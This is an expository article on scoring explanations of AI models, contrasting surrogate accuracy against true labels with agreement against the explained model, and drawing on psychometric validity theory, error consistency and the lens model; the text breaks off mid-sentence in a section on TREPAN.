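# Accuracy versus agreement as validation criteria for explanations of AI models

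## Two ways to score an explanation: against the right answer or against the model

An explanation of an AI model is a human-readable account of how the model gets from its inputs to its outputs. Deep neural networks and many other modern models involve too many numerical operations for anyone to read directly, so doctors, judges, engineers and regulators use explanations to decide how far to rely on a model. Explanations can be wrong, and researchers score them in several ways. Two common scores treat the explanation as a predictor. Accuracy compares its predictions with the right answers, and agreement compares them with the model's outputs. Both scores are often high at once, but they support different conclusions, and an explanation with high accuracy can still misdescribe the model.

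Suppose a hospital uses a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that vote on each case, to predict which patients will develop diabetes. No clinician can trace several hundred trees by hand, so the hospital's analysts fit one small decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about blood sugar, weight and age, to approximate the forest's predictions. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, did this with a real forest for diabetes risk, and a physician confirmed a causal issue found through their explanations.

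The forest is the explained model, the AI model whose behaviour people want to understand. The small tree is a surrogate, a simpler or more accessible model that people study in place of the explained model. A surrogate need not be small. Researchers who cannot look inside a commercial language model sometimes study an openly available one instead. Feature attributions are another common kind of explanation. They score each input feature for its contribution to an output, so for one patient an attribution might assign most of a high risk estimate to blood sugar and a little to age. Both surrogates and attributions can serve as evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The hospital might use its tree to argue that the forest relies on medically sensible measurements, but that argument holds only if the tree accurately represents the forest.

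### Accuracy, agreement and faithfulness

Write M for the explained model, S for the surrogate, x for a case and y for the true label of that case, here whether the patient went on to develop diabetes. Over n test cases,

accuracy of S = (number of cases where S(x) = y) / n

agreement of S with M = (number of cases where S(x) = M(x)) / n

The formulas for accuracy and agreement differ only in the criterion, the outside standard against which the evaluator checks the predictions. *A Survey Of Methods for Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) describes agreement as the ordinary accuracy calculation with the model's prediction in place of the real value. For numerical outputs such as prices, researchers use a measure of fit instead of a count of matches, but they still have to choose the criterion. A feature attribution makes no predictions, so an evaluator needs an extra step before applying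 either formula, such as asking people to guess the output from the input and the attribution.

Many papers use the word fidelity for agreement, but usage varies. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, cites 34 papers for a metric it calls Output Faithfulness, which compares only outputs. One of those papers, by Moradi and Samwald, calculates fidelity for each class against either the true labels or the model's predictions, so it uses the word for both accuracy and agreement. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), by Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration, reserves the word for the match between an explanation and the model's internal mechanisms.

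That match is closer to what most researchers now call faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reports what the model's outputs depend on. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and separates it from plausibility, or how convincing people find the explanation. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) instead refers to the model's behaviour on a particular input, leaving reasoning out of the definition. Its example is a clinician who uses an explanation to check whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. If the explanation is unfaithful, the clinician may rely on the diagnosis for the wrong reasons.

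An explanation can be faithful to the model and still score poorly against the right answer. Lago and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates sick from healthy patients by reading patient information in the background of a scan. A heat map that highlights the background would score poorly against an expert's outline of the tumour, but it would correctly show what the flawed classifier relies on. Anyone deciding whether to use the classifier would want to see it.

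Nobody can observe faithfulness directly in a large model, so researchers estimate it through proxies that rest on different assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, calls faithfulness an open validation problem for that reason. One proxy is agreement, but two systems can produce the same outputs for different reasons. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, illustrate this with Quicksort and Mergesort, which sort a list in different ways but always return the same result. Comparing their results could never reveal which one a computer was running.

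Jacovi and Goldberg found that much of the literature nevertheless assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. This assumption is partly useful, because a surrogate whose output differs from the model's has misdescribed the model on that case. But inferring the same reasoning from the same predictions fails for the sorting procedures, and there is no general reason to accept that inference elsewhere. Bastani and colleagues rely on it when they write that a decision tree mirrors the computation of the original model as long as it approximates the model well.

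Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, discusses models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Most of these models use age and criminal history but not race, although both factors correlate with race in the data Rudin has worked with. A surrogate that uses race could therefore match such a model's predictions fairly well while misdescribing how the model calculates them. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake in its analysis of COMPAS, a proprietary risk tool used in American courts. ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and may not use race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history.

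The same thing could happen in the hospital. If the forest relies on the number of earlier admissions, and older patients have more of them, a tree that splits on age may match the forest on nearly every record in the archive. Someone would see the difference only by changing a patient's age in the record, keeping the number of admissions fixed, and finding that the forest's output did not change.

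Measurements on language models suggest that such divergence is common. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families on 3,270 yes-or-no reading questions. It measured how strongly each model favoured one answer over the other, and how far that preference shifted when individual sentences were deleted from the prompt. The median squared correlation between pairs of models was 0.72 for the preferences but only 0.45 for the effects of the deletions, so models that gave similar answers often depended on different sentences.

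Part of the 0.72 arose because the questions have right answers and most of the models usually answer them correctly. For one pair, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, the squared correlation between preferences was 0.66 over all questions. When Chlenski and colleagues separated the questions by their true answer, it fell to 0.42 for yes and 0.35 for no. Among questions that both models answered correctly, the deletion effects matched better than the preferences did. The size of the gap between 0.72 and 0.45 therefore depends on the questions as well as the models.

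### How much agreement two accurate models produce anyway

In a task with two classes, the forest and the tree can agree often simply because both are usually right. Suppose each is right on 90% of 1,000 test patients, and so wrong on 100. They agree on a patient exactly when both are right or both are wrong, so at these accuracies their agreement depends only on how much their errors overlap. If they have no errors in common, they agree on 800 patients. If they err on the same 100 patients, they agree on all 1,000. If their errors are independent, meaning that the tree errs on 10% of patients whether or not the forest does, both are right on 810 and both are wrong on 10, so they agree on 820.

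Agreement of 80% is thus the least that these two accuracies allow. For a model with accuracy p and a surrogate with accuracy q, Geirhos and colleagues give the lower limit as |p + q − 1| and the upper limit as 1 − |p − q|. They also supply a score, error consistency, that removes the agreement due to chance. It applies Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to compare two raters, to the pattern of right and wrong answers:

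expected agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

error consistency κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If both accuracies are 0.9, expected agreement is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. A κ of 0 means the two predictors match no more often than independent ones would, and a κ of 1 means they match on every case.

| Overlap of errors | Agreement | Share of the model's errors that the surrogate reproduces | Error consistency κ |
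|---|---|---|---|
| None in common | 80% | 0% | −0.11 |
| Independent | 82% | 10% | 0 |
| All in common | 100% | 100% | 1 |

Agreement equals 80% plus a fifth of the share of the forest's errors that the tree reproduces, so reproducing ten more of the forest's hundred errors raises agreement by only two percentage points.

Rudin objects that nobody can trust a surrogate with 90% agreement, because it is wrong about the model a tenth of the time. Her objection is even stronger where the forest errs. If the tree and the forest are still each 90% accurate and agree on 90% of patients, the tree disagrees with the forest on half of the patients whom the forest gets wrong, but on only one in eighteen of those whom it gets right. A tree with perfect accuracy would also agree with the forest 90% of the time, but it would reproduce none of the forest's errors. Its κ would be 0, because any perfect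 predictor must match the forest exactly that often.

The problem grows as models become more accurate. If the forest and the tree are each right on 99% of patients, they must agree on at least 98%, and the tree can reach 98% agreement without reproducing any of the forest's errors.

Geirhos and colleagues developed error consistency to compare image-recognition networks with people. One network they tested, CORnet-S, was designed to imitate the primate visual system and had led a benchmark that compares networks with brain and behavioural data. On images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, CORnet-S had an error consistency of 0.066 with human observers, and ResNet-50, an ordinary network, had 0.068. Human observers scored 0.331 with one another. CORnet-S and ResNet-50 scored 0.711 with each other, so they failed on much the same images.

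Error consistency corrects only for chance. The highest value that Geirhos and colleagues found was 0.793, between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, two networks that differ in design and greatly in depth but learned from the same image collection. A surrogate may therefore share many errors with its model only because both learned from the same data, or because some cases are hard for any predictor. The score also becomes unstable as accuracies approach 100%, because its denominator shrinks towards zero and a few errors determine the result. Many publications also report an incorrect confidence interval for kappa, so Geirhos and colleagues simulated large numbers of independent observers to get a better one.

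With three or more classes, comparing only whether models are right or wrong loses information. If the correct answer is A, and one model answers B while another answers C, error consistency counts the pair as a match. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed CAPA, a measure that avoids this. It multiplies the probabilities that two models assign to each answer option, adds up the products, averages over questions, then subtracts the agreement that independent models of the same strength would show. They use probabilities because two models that split 49 to 51 and 51 to 49 between two options give different top answers, although their probabilities barely differ. With two classes and only top answers available, CAPA gives the same value as error consistency.

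### The fidelity-accuracy dilemma

The conflict between accuracy and agreement is older than deep learning. In the 1990s, researchers worked on rule extraction, deriving if-then rules from a trained neural network so that people could read what it had learned. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle surveyed these methods in 1995 and proposed four criteria for rule quality, which Zhou (2004) sets out in *Rule Extraction*. Fidelity, or agreement, is the percentage of test examples that the rules and the network classify the same way. Accuracy is the percentage that the rules classify correctly. Consistency means that separate training sessions yield rules that classify test examples alike, which is close to what psychologists call reliability. Comprehensibility depends on the number of rules and the number of conditions in each.

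Zhou accepted that each criterion makes sense alone but argued that no one can always pursue all four together. His proof adds to the test set one case that the network gets wrong and adjusts the rules to handle it. If the rules give the network's answer, their accuracy falls, and if they give the true answer, their fidelity (agreement with the network) falls. In a two-class task they must do one or the other, while with more classes they can also miss both. Zhou named this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. He had met it in practice with an algorithm that he and his colleagues had published, which produced rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy under one configuration and the reverse under another. He could not use the framework of Andrews and colleagues to choose between them.

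The step also explains why the two scores so often move together. On every case the model gets right, a surrogate gets credit on both scores or neither, so the scores can differ only on the model's errors. In a two-class task, a surrogate's accuracy and agreement therefore never differ by more than the model's error rate, which is ten percentage points for the hospital's forest. Across a set of candidate trees, most of the variation in both scores will usually come from the 900 patients the forest classifies correctly, so we can learn very little about the other 100 from a strong correlation between the scores.

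Zhou's solution was to ask what the rules are for. Sometimes people want a predictor that is both accurate and readable, and use the network only as a tool for obtaining it, which Zhou calls rule extraction *using* neural networks. The hospital would be in this position if it planned to retire the forest and give the tree to its clinicians. The evaluator should then judge the tree on accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility but not on agreement, because there is no benefit in copying the mistakes of a model no longer in use. Several research groups had already reported rules that generalised better than the networks they came from. Raising the agreement of such rules to 100% would reduce their accuracy to that of the network.

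In other cases people want to know how the network works, which Zhou describes as rule extraction *for* neural networks. A hospital has this aim if it keeps the forest in service and uses the tree to understand it. The criteria are then agreement, consistency and comprehensibility, and accuracy should be dropped. Zhou adds that rules more accurate than the network are undesirable for this purpose because they cannot show how the network operates.

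*Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?* (Bewley, 2020) argues that when the aim is to understand a model that will stay in use, a surrogate that generalises better than the model is "an actively bad result", because it can obscure the model's limitations. Suppose the forest underestimates the risk of slim patients with a family history of diabetes, and the tree happens to classify them correctly. A safety reviewer who reads the tree finds a sensible rule for these patients, becomes more confident in the forest's handling of them, and approves the forest, even though it does not follow that rule.

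Eshbaugh's *Faithful to What?* (2025) gives a case of this kind using California house prices. Eshbaugh trained a neural network on districts in the middle 80% of the income range and fitted a linear surrogate to its outputs. Within that range, the surrogate's error against true prices was 0.199 higher than the network's. In the richest tenth of districts, which were not in its training data, the network's error rose from 0.519 to 0.927, and the surrogate's error was 0.086 lower than the network's. Agreement, measured as the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the surrogate captured, was about 0.65 in both groups. An evaluator who looked only at how accurately the surrogate predicted true prices would have underestimated how much the network's accuracy had fallen.

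Eshbaugh also documents the opposite pattern. For medical insurance costs, a linear surrogate captured 0.92 of the variation in a network's outputs but only 0.67 of the variation in the true costs. The network itself captured 0.87 of the variation in true costs, and a linear model that Eshbaugh trained directly on the data captured 0.78. By Zhou's standard, the 0.67 is not a fault in a surrogate meant to explain the network. But someone using the surrogate to understand what drives medical costs would have done better with the linear model trained directly on the data.

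Bewley is mainly interested in agents, systems that act repeatedly in an environment. For agents, an evaluator who chooses agreement must still decide which situations to measure it on. When a surrogate takes control, its small departures from the original agent lead it into situations the original would rarely have met. Bewley cites his own study, in which decision trees imitated car-driving programs. The largest trees scored above 99.9% on unseen test data, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. He lists three legitimate bases for an agreement score: the situations the original agent meets, those the surrogate meets, and those of special interest. He expects them to give different results. The hospital can likewise choose which patients to include. Agreement over all patients mostly reflects easy cases, whereas agreement over the 100 patients the forest misjudged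 shows directly how many of its errors the tree reproduces.

Bewley sees no coherent halfway point between replacing a model and explaining it, and he regards accuracy as irrelevant and misleading when the aim is to explain. He is right that accuracy should not count as a merit of an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly argue that a test of faithfulness should not use human-provided correct answers, because people need to interpret a model's wrong predictions just as much as its right ones. Correct answers are still useful for interpreting agreement, however. An evaluator needs the accuracies of both the model and the surrogate to work out how much agreement chance alone would produce, and needs the true labels to identify the model's errors, where the surrogate is least likely to match the model by accident.

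## What psychological testing requires of a valid measure

Psychologists had to check measures of unobservable things long before anyone had to explain machine-learning models. A questionnaire may score a person's anxiety, but nobody can compare the score with the anxiety itself. Validity theory covers what evidence can support an interpretation of such a score. Petersen's textbook chapter *Validity* uses the definition in the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations publish jointly. Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation of test scores for a given use. Petersen therefore avoids calling any test valid without qualification, since the same scores may support a diagnosis well but a forecast of behaviour poorly.

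In this scheme, the hospital's small decision tree is the test. The analysts want it to measure which facts about a patient the forest's outputs depend on, and how. Psychologists call an unobserved property like this a construct. Accuracy and agreement are two ways of checking the tree against an outside standard. The founders of validity theory wrote about people, so applying their ideas to the tree is an analogy, although AI researchers have recently applied parts of the theory to language models and to explanations.

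### Criterion validity

Criterion validity is how strongly test scores relate to a criterion that people care about. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes an employer who does not care whether workers can manipulate blocks, but uses a block test because its scores predict something he does care about. Likewise, as Zhou argued, the true label is the right criterion if the hospital replaces the forest with the tree.

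Good criteria for validating a test are scarce. A university that wants to know whether an admissions test predicts successful careers would have to wait decades, so researchers use earlier outcomes instead, such as grades or a finished dissertation. Such substitutes can be contaminated, meaning they include something irrelevant, as when a supervisor's rating of an employee partly reflects how much the supervisor likes him. They can also be deficient, meaning they omit something relevant, as when the supervisor never sees half of the employee's work.

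The true label has both faults as a criterion for the basis of the forest's outputs. It reflects everything that led a patient to develop diabetes, including facts that the forest does not use, and it does not reflect the forest's errors. It is a criterion for a different construct, the patient's disease. The forest's own output is a better criterion because it comes from the forest, but it is still deficient because it does not show what the forest's prediction for a patient depended on.

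Petersen uses contamination in a narrower sense, for artificial commonality between a measure and its criterion. *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) describes such a case. ChatGPT and human raters read transcripts of speed dates and scored the romantic attraction between the daters. ChatGPT's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.21 to 0.35, but both sets of scores correlated at only about 0.12 with whether the daters exchanged contact details. ChatGPT and the raters had both treated negation as a sign of rejection, although it weakly predicted attraction in these transcripts. Anyone who used the human ratings as the criterion would have overrated ChatGPT. Pita, writing about language models that classify texts for social scientists, concludes that matching human coders shows reliability but does not establish validity.

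### Construct validity

Cronbach and Meehl developed the idea of construct validity for cases where no available criterion is adequate. They imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to justify using the test to predict sweating. But if the test's designer claims that it measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it measures academic ambition, and the designer then needs other evidence. For example, the scores should also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness and have almost no correlation with vocational aims. Cronbach and Meehl use the term "nomological network" for the system of laws that connects a construct to other constructs and to observations. The designer's interpretation gains support each time the scores match a prediction from this network.

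An explanation of the forest also has consequences that people can check. If the forest relies on earlier admissions rather than age, its prediction should stay the same when the age in a record is changed, and it should do worse at a hospital that records admissions carelessly. A tree that splits on age does not imply either result.

A poor criterion can still be a good starting point. People first accepted the mercury thermometer because its readings roughly matched what felt hot to the touch. They came to trust it over touch because it gave more regular results, for instance for melting points. Agreement can be a similar starting point for judging trees. A tree that often contradicts the forest is clearly a bad description of it, so analysts can reasonably discard it. Later evidence may then justify choosing a tree with lower agreement. A tree with 93% agreement that correctly predicts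 what happens when someone alters a record is a better account of the forest than a tree with 95% agreement that gets those predictions wrong.

Cronbach and Meehl also recommend watching how people arrive at their answers. If many students lose marks on a mathematics test because they misread the questions, the examiner can't assume that a low score shows weak mathematics. Experiments can provide stronger evidence. The psychologist Porteus found that patients who had undergone brain surgery did worse on his maze test but no worse on conventional verbal tests, and he argued that this made the mazes a better measure of planning. Psychologists can rarely intervene in people so drastically, but the hospital's analysts can change any field in any record and rerun the forest as often as they like.

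Cronbach and Meehl want an estimate of how valid a test is, rather than a verdict that it is valid. Suppose creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. At least 16% of the reliable variation in the creativity scores (0.40 squared) is then irrelevant to creativity, so at most 84% is relevant. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with performance on creative problems in a laboratory, the relevant share is at least about 36% (0.60 squared).

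The upper limit depends on the assumption that knowledge is irrelevant to creativity. No one can make a similar assumption about an accurate forest, because much of what it relies on does predict diabetes. The analysts therefore cannot count every overlap between the tree and the truth against the tree, and they need another way to measure how much of the tree's agreement with the forest is specific to the forest.

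### Convergent and discriminant evidence

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) argued that a new measure needs both convergent evidence, which shows that different methods of measuring the same construct give similar results, and discriminant evidence, which shows that measures of different constructs give different results. Without discriminant evidence, a test may correlate well with measures of many different constructs and not measure any specific one.

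A classic case is a test of social intelligence that R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Its memory, comprehension and vocabulary subtests correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31. They correlated with the matching subtests of a general mental alertness test at 0.31 for memory, 0.48 for comprehension and 0.47 for vocabulary. The social vocabulary subtest therefore predicted ordinary vocabulary better than it predicted the other parts of social intelligence, and the data gave no reason to treat social intelligence as a separate ability.

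Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring several traits by several methods and tabulating all the correlations. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate substantially, and more strongly than measures of different traits, whether those use the same method or different ones. The traits should also relate to one another in the same pattern across methods. Published data often failed these requirements because the method influenced the scores more than the trait did. In one study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, while ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association measure of courtesy.

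We can apply this scheme to explanations by treating the explained models as traits and the explanation methods as testing methods. Suppose the hospital uses two methods to compute feature attributions for both its forest and a neural network. The two attributions for the forest should resemble each other more than either resembles an attribution for the network, even one produced by the same method. If a method gives much the same attribution for both models even though they rely on different facts, the attribution mostly reflects the method.

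*Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) applies part of this directly to explanations that describe a model in human-readable concepts. It holds that two measures of faithfulness should correlate with each other, and that a measure of faithfulness should correlate significantly less with a measure of readability.

AI researchers have more often applied these ideas to benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks they use to compare models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models and found that 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity. Among other things, it advises designers to measure "the phenomenon and only the phenomenon", which is a plain version of the discriminant requirement. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) tests 56 benchmarks for convergent and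 discriminant validity, but its discriminant analyses do not account for general ability, which may raise a model's scores on many benchmarks whatever those benchmarks are meant to measure. Accuracy creates the same difficulty for explanations, because any two good predictors of diabetes will agree about most patients.

### The discriminant test

Cronbach and Meehl discuss a measure that failed for a similar reason. Researchers had scored people's empathy by how well those people predicted the questionnaire answers of someone they had briefly observed. A mathematical analysis showed that the scores depended on how the person predicting saw people in general, so a high score was not evidence of insight into the person observed. Similarly, a tree may predict the forest well only because it would predict any competent model well.

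The remedy is to score the explanation against a second model too. Let M be the explained model, S the surrogate, and N a control, a model about as accurate as M but with a different basis. Then calculate

D = agreement of S with M − agreement of S with N

On every patient for whom M and N give the same output, S matches both or neither, so that patient has no effect on D. In a two-class task, S must match exactly one of them on each remaining patient. Over n patients, therefore,

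D = (a − b) / n

where a is the number of patients on whom M and N differ and S matches M, and b is the number on whom they differ and S matches N. The test ignores the easy cases that dominate an ordinary agreement score.

Suppose the forest and the control are each right on 900 of 1,000 patients, with independent errors. They are both wrong on 10 patients and differ on 180. A perfect predictor of diabetes agrees with each of them on 90% of patients, so its D is zero. Suppose a tree is also 90% accurate and agrees with the forest on 90% of patients, but its errors are independent of the control's. It agrees with the control on only 82%, so its D is eight percentage points. The two surrogates score the same on agreement with the forest, although only the tree reproduces any of the forest's errors.

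The usefulness of D depends heavily on the choice of control. If the control were only 80% accurate, the perfect predictor would get a D of ten points without reproducing any of the forest's errors. If the control had learned almost the same function as the forest, the two would differ on too few patients for the result to mean much. A control trained on the same records helps remove agreement that comes from shared data or hard patients. Error consistency does not remove this agreement.

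A surrogate that passes may still match the forest's outputs for the wrong reasons, as the tree that splits on age might on archived records. The analysts can make the test stricter by including altered records, because two models that rely on different facts will often respond differently to the changes, even if their outputs were the same on the original records.

### Models of human judges

The closest precedent for surrogate models is research on human judges. In the 1950s and 1960s, psychologists gave clinicians numerical patient profiles, recorded their judgment on each, and fitted a formula to the judgments. The formula was usually linear, meaning a weighted sum of the numbers, which psychologists call cues. It approximated the clinician's judgments as the surrogate tree approximates the forest's predictions.

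Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, argued that even a formula that predicted every judgment perfectly would not reveal the judge's mental process. For two cues X and Y, the formulas X + Y and √(X² + Y² + 2XY) give the same result whenever X + Y is not negative, so no collection of such judgments could show which one the judge was using. Hoffman took the term "paramorphic" from mineralogy, where calcite is a paramorph of aragonite because both are calcium carbonate but have different crystal structures. A paramorphic representation likewise captures some properties of the judgments without identifying the process behind them. Hoffman thought this was enough for scientific purposes, but a safety reviewer who wants to know how the forest will treat unusual patients needs more.

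Hoffman also showed that a formula fitted to a person's judgments can give weight to a cue that person never saw. Suppose the judgments correlate at 0.4 with one cue and not at all with another, and the two cues correlate with each other at 0.707. The best-fitting linear formula gives the first cue a weight of 0.8 and the second a weight of −0.566, even if the judge never saw the second cue. Rudin objects to ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS on similar grounds, because a model fitted to COMPAS scores may use race even if COMPAS does not.

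In another of Hoffman's examples, a counselling psychologist explained how he rated people's sociability from eight personality scores. He described patterns in which pairs of scores acted together and extreme values counted most. Hoffman turned this account into a formula and chose the weights that best fitted the ratings. The formula's predictions correlated with the psychologist's ratings at 0.88, while those from a plain weighted sum of the original scores correlated at 0.91. The psychologist's description of his reasoning therefore did not improve predictions of his ratings. By Hoffman's argument, however, the success of the weighted sum did not show that the psychologist was simply adding up scores.

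Language models present the same ambiguity. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) fits several similar surrogates to a language model's choices and uses them to identify which attribute of the options drove each choice. The main results barely changed between surrogates, but one surrogate differed from the others more often in the attribute it identified. Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, treats such disagreement as a failure of measurement. Two thermometers with learned calibration may both pass the usual tests of prediction and still disagree in a way that depends on the temperature, in which case neither measures it reliably.

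### The lens model equation

Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, asked whether a formula fitted to a clinician's judgments could predict the truth better than the clinician. He used the lens model, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik and treats a judge as viewing the world through a set of imperfect cues. The analyst fits one linear regression that predicts the truth from the cues, and another that predicts the judgments from the same cues. The lens model equation, in the form that Goldberg took from Tucker, is

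r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

- r_a is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the judgments and the truth.
- R_e is the predictability of the environment, the correlation between the truth and the regression fitted to it.
- R_s is the predictability of the judge, the correlation between the judgments and the regression fitted to them.
- G is matching, the correlation between the predictions of the two regressions.
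- C is the correlation between the two sets of residuals, the parts of the truth and of the judgments that the regressions miss.

The regression fitted to the judgments is the model of the judge. Because it is linear, it has no residual of its own, so we can find its correlation with the truth by setting R_s to 1. The equation then reduces to

r_m = G·R_e

Suppose that R_e is 0.8, R_s is 0.7, G is 0.9 and C is 0. The judge's answers correlate with the truth at 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.50, and those of the model of the judge at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The model is much more accurate than the judge, but it explains only 0.7² = 49% of the variance in the judge's answers.

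R_s does not appear in the formula for r_m. If we hold the other values fixed and vary only the judge's predictability, the model's accuracy does not change:

| Judge's predictability R_s | Variance in judgments that the model explains | Judge's correlation with truth | Model's correlation with truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 0.14 | 0.72 |

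The model's correlation of 0.72 with the truth does not alone show whether the model described the judge completely or hardly at all.

Goldberg tested the idea on 29 clinical psychologists who had used 861 psychiatric patients' scores on 11 scales of the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, to judge whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. For 86% of the clinicians, the linear model fitted to their judgments was more accurate than they were. The typical correlation with the diagnosis was 0.31 for the models and 0.28 for the clinicians. When Goldberg fitted the models to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the models were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons. R_s, the correlation between a model's predictions and its clinician's judgments, averaged 0.77, so a typical model explained roughly 59% of the variance in those judgments.

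His explanation was that clinicians are inconsistent. When they are tired or distracted, they judge identical profiles differently on different days, and a formula removes this random error. Averaging the judgments of all 29 clinicians also cancels out much of the error, and the average was slightly more accurate than the model fitted to it (0.35 against 0.33).

Unlike a person taking a test, whose score can vary from day to day, a trained random forest gives the same output every time for the same record. Whatever a surrogate fails to capture is therefore a repeatable part of the forest's behaviour. If that part has no relation to the truth, dropping it makes the surrogate more accurate, but it also hides a stable pattern of errors from anyone who uses the surrogate to judge the forest.

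Even for the clinicians, random error accounted for only part of the difference between their judgments and the linear models' predictions. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* (1995), a reanalysis of the same judgments, found that models that also included the scatter of a patient's scores fitted the judgments better than the linear model did. It also found systematic patterns in the nonlinearity that made psychological sense. Goldberg himself remarked that researchers had used linear models, "probably somewhat inappropriately", to explain how clinicians combine cues.

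A surrogate can outperform a judge without describing the judge. *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) reported that linear models with random weights also did better than real judges. Researchers in such work code each cue so that it rises or falls steadily with the outcome. Much of the models' success may therefore come from choosing sensible cues and adding them up consistently, rather than from anything specific to the judge.

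Researchers now apply the lens model to language models directly. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) uses it to compare how language models and organisations weight the same cues when they make decisions. *Represented but misread* (2026) adds a second lens inside the language model to separate the information the model encodes from the information it uses in its answer. A surrogate fitted only to cues and answers cannot show whether an error arose in encoding the information or in using it.

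### Does validity concern the use of a score or its cause?

Psychologists disagree about what validity is. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane treat it as a property of how scores are interpreted and used. The *Standards* follow this view and group the evidence for validity under five headings. These have rough equivalents in the case of the hospital's tree.

| Source of evidence | Question about a psychological test | Question about the tree |
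|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the items cover the construct? | Do the test patients include the cases that the forest gets wrong? |
| Response processes | Do people answer in the way the test assumes? | Does the forest respond to altered records as the tree implies? |
| Internal structure | Do the items relate to one another as the theory says? | Does each branch match the forest, or do a few easy branches produce the score? |
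| Relations to other variables | Do the scores correlate with measures of the same construct more than with others? | Does the tree match the forest better than it matches a control? |
| Consequences | What happens when people act on the scores? | Do clinicians who read the tree rely on the forest in the right cases? |

Kane asks test users to write out the chain of inferences from the score to the decision and defend each one. For the tree, the first step might be scoring, which turns raw outputs into a figure of 95% agreement. Generalisation extends that result from the 1,000 test patients to all similar patients. Extrapolation goes from matching outputs to the claim that the forest relies on blood sugar, weight and age. The last step is the decision to approve the forest. A larger sample strengthens generalisation but not extrapolation, which is the weakest step in the argument.

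Denny Borsboom finds this approach too broad. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) sets out Borsboom's alternative, which has two conditions: the construct must exist, and differences in the construct must cause differences in the scores. For an explanation, the second condition means that if the analysts rebuilt the forest to ignore earlier admissions, the explanation should no longer mention them. A tree fitted only to the true labels fails this condition because the forest had no influence on it. The tree would stay the same whatever the forest relied on, even if it agreed with the forest on 95% of patients.

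Freiesleben thinks Borsboom's conditions are too demanding for capabilities such as reasoning, because it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to have reasoning as an internal property. He prefers Cronbach and Meehl's network, which defines a construct by its relations to other constructs and to observations. Research on the internal workings of models might eventually satisfy Borsboom's conditions, but Freiesleben thinks it has so far mainly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours, such as addition.

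His objection has less force for many explanations. Whether the forest's output for a given patient depends on age is a definite fact about a computer program, and anyone can check it by changing the age. The difficulty returns when an explanation uses broader terms, such as the claim that a language model gave an answer because it was planning ahead. To test this, researchers would first have to say what in the model counts as planning.

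An attribution could meet Borsboom's criterion by changing whenever the forest's basis changed, yet clinicians could still misread it and trust the forest with the wrong patients. For Kane, that would undermine the argument for using the attribution in the clinic, whereas Borsboom would see it as a problem with how people use a valid measure. A hospital that wants to approve the forest on the strength of an explanation has to check both whether the attribution tracks the forest's basis and whether clinicians interpret it correctly, whichever of these it calls validity.

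## Surrogate models scored for both accuracy and agreement

Researchers have scored surrogates for both accuracy and agreement since the 1990s. An early example is Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995), which presented TREPAN, an algorithm that grows a decision tree to describe a trained neural network.

### Decision trees grown by querying a network

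An ordinary tree-growing algorithm learns from a fixed set of labelled examples. Each split divides the examples further, so very few are left for choosing the lowest splits. TREPAN avoids this shortage by generating more cases, drawing each feature's value at random from that feature's distribution in the training data. It labels these cases with the network's outputs, which also replace the true labels of the training examples. Before choosing a split, it examines at least 1,000 cases that satisfy all the conditions leading to that point in the tree.

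TREPAN also extends the tree where doing so could raise agreement most. At each step it expands the node with the highest value of

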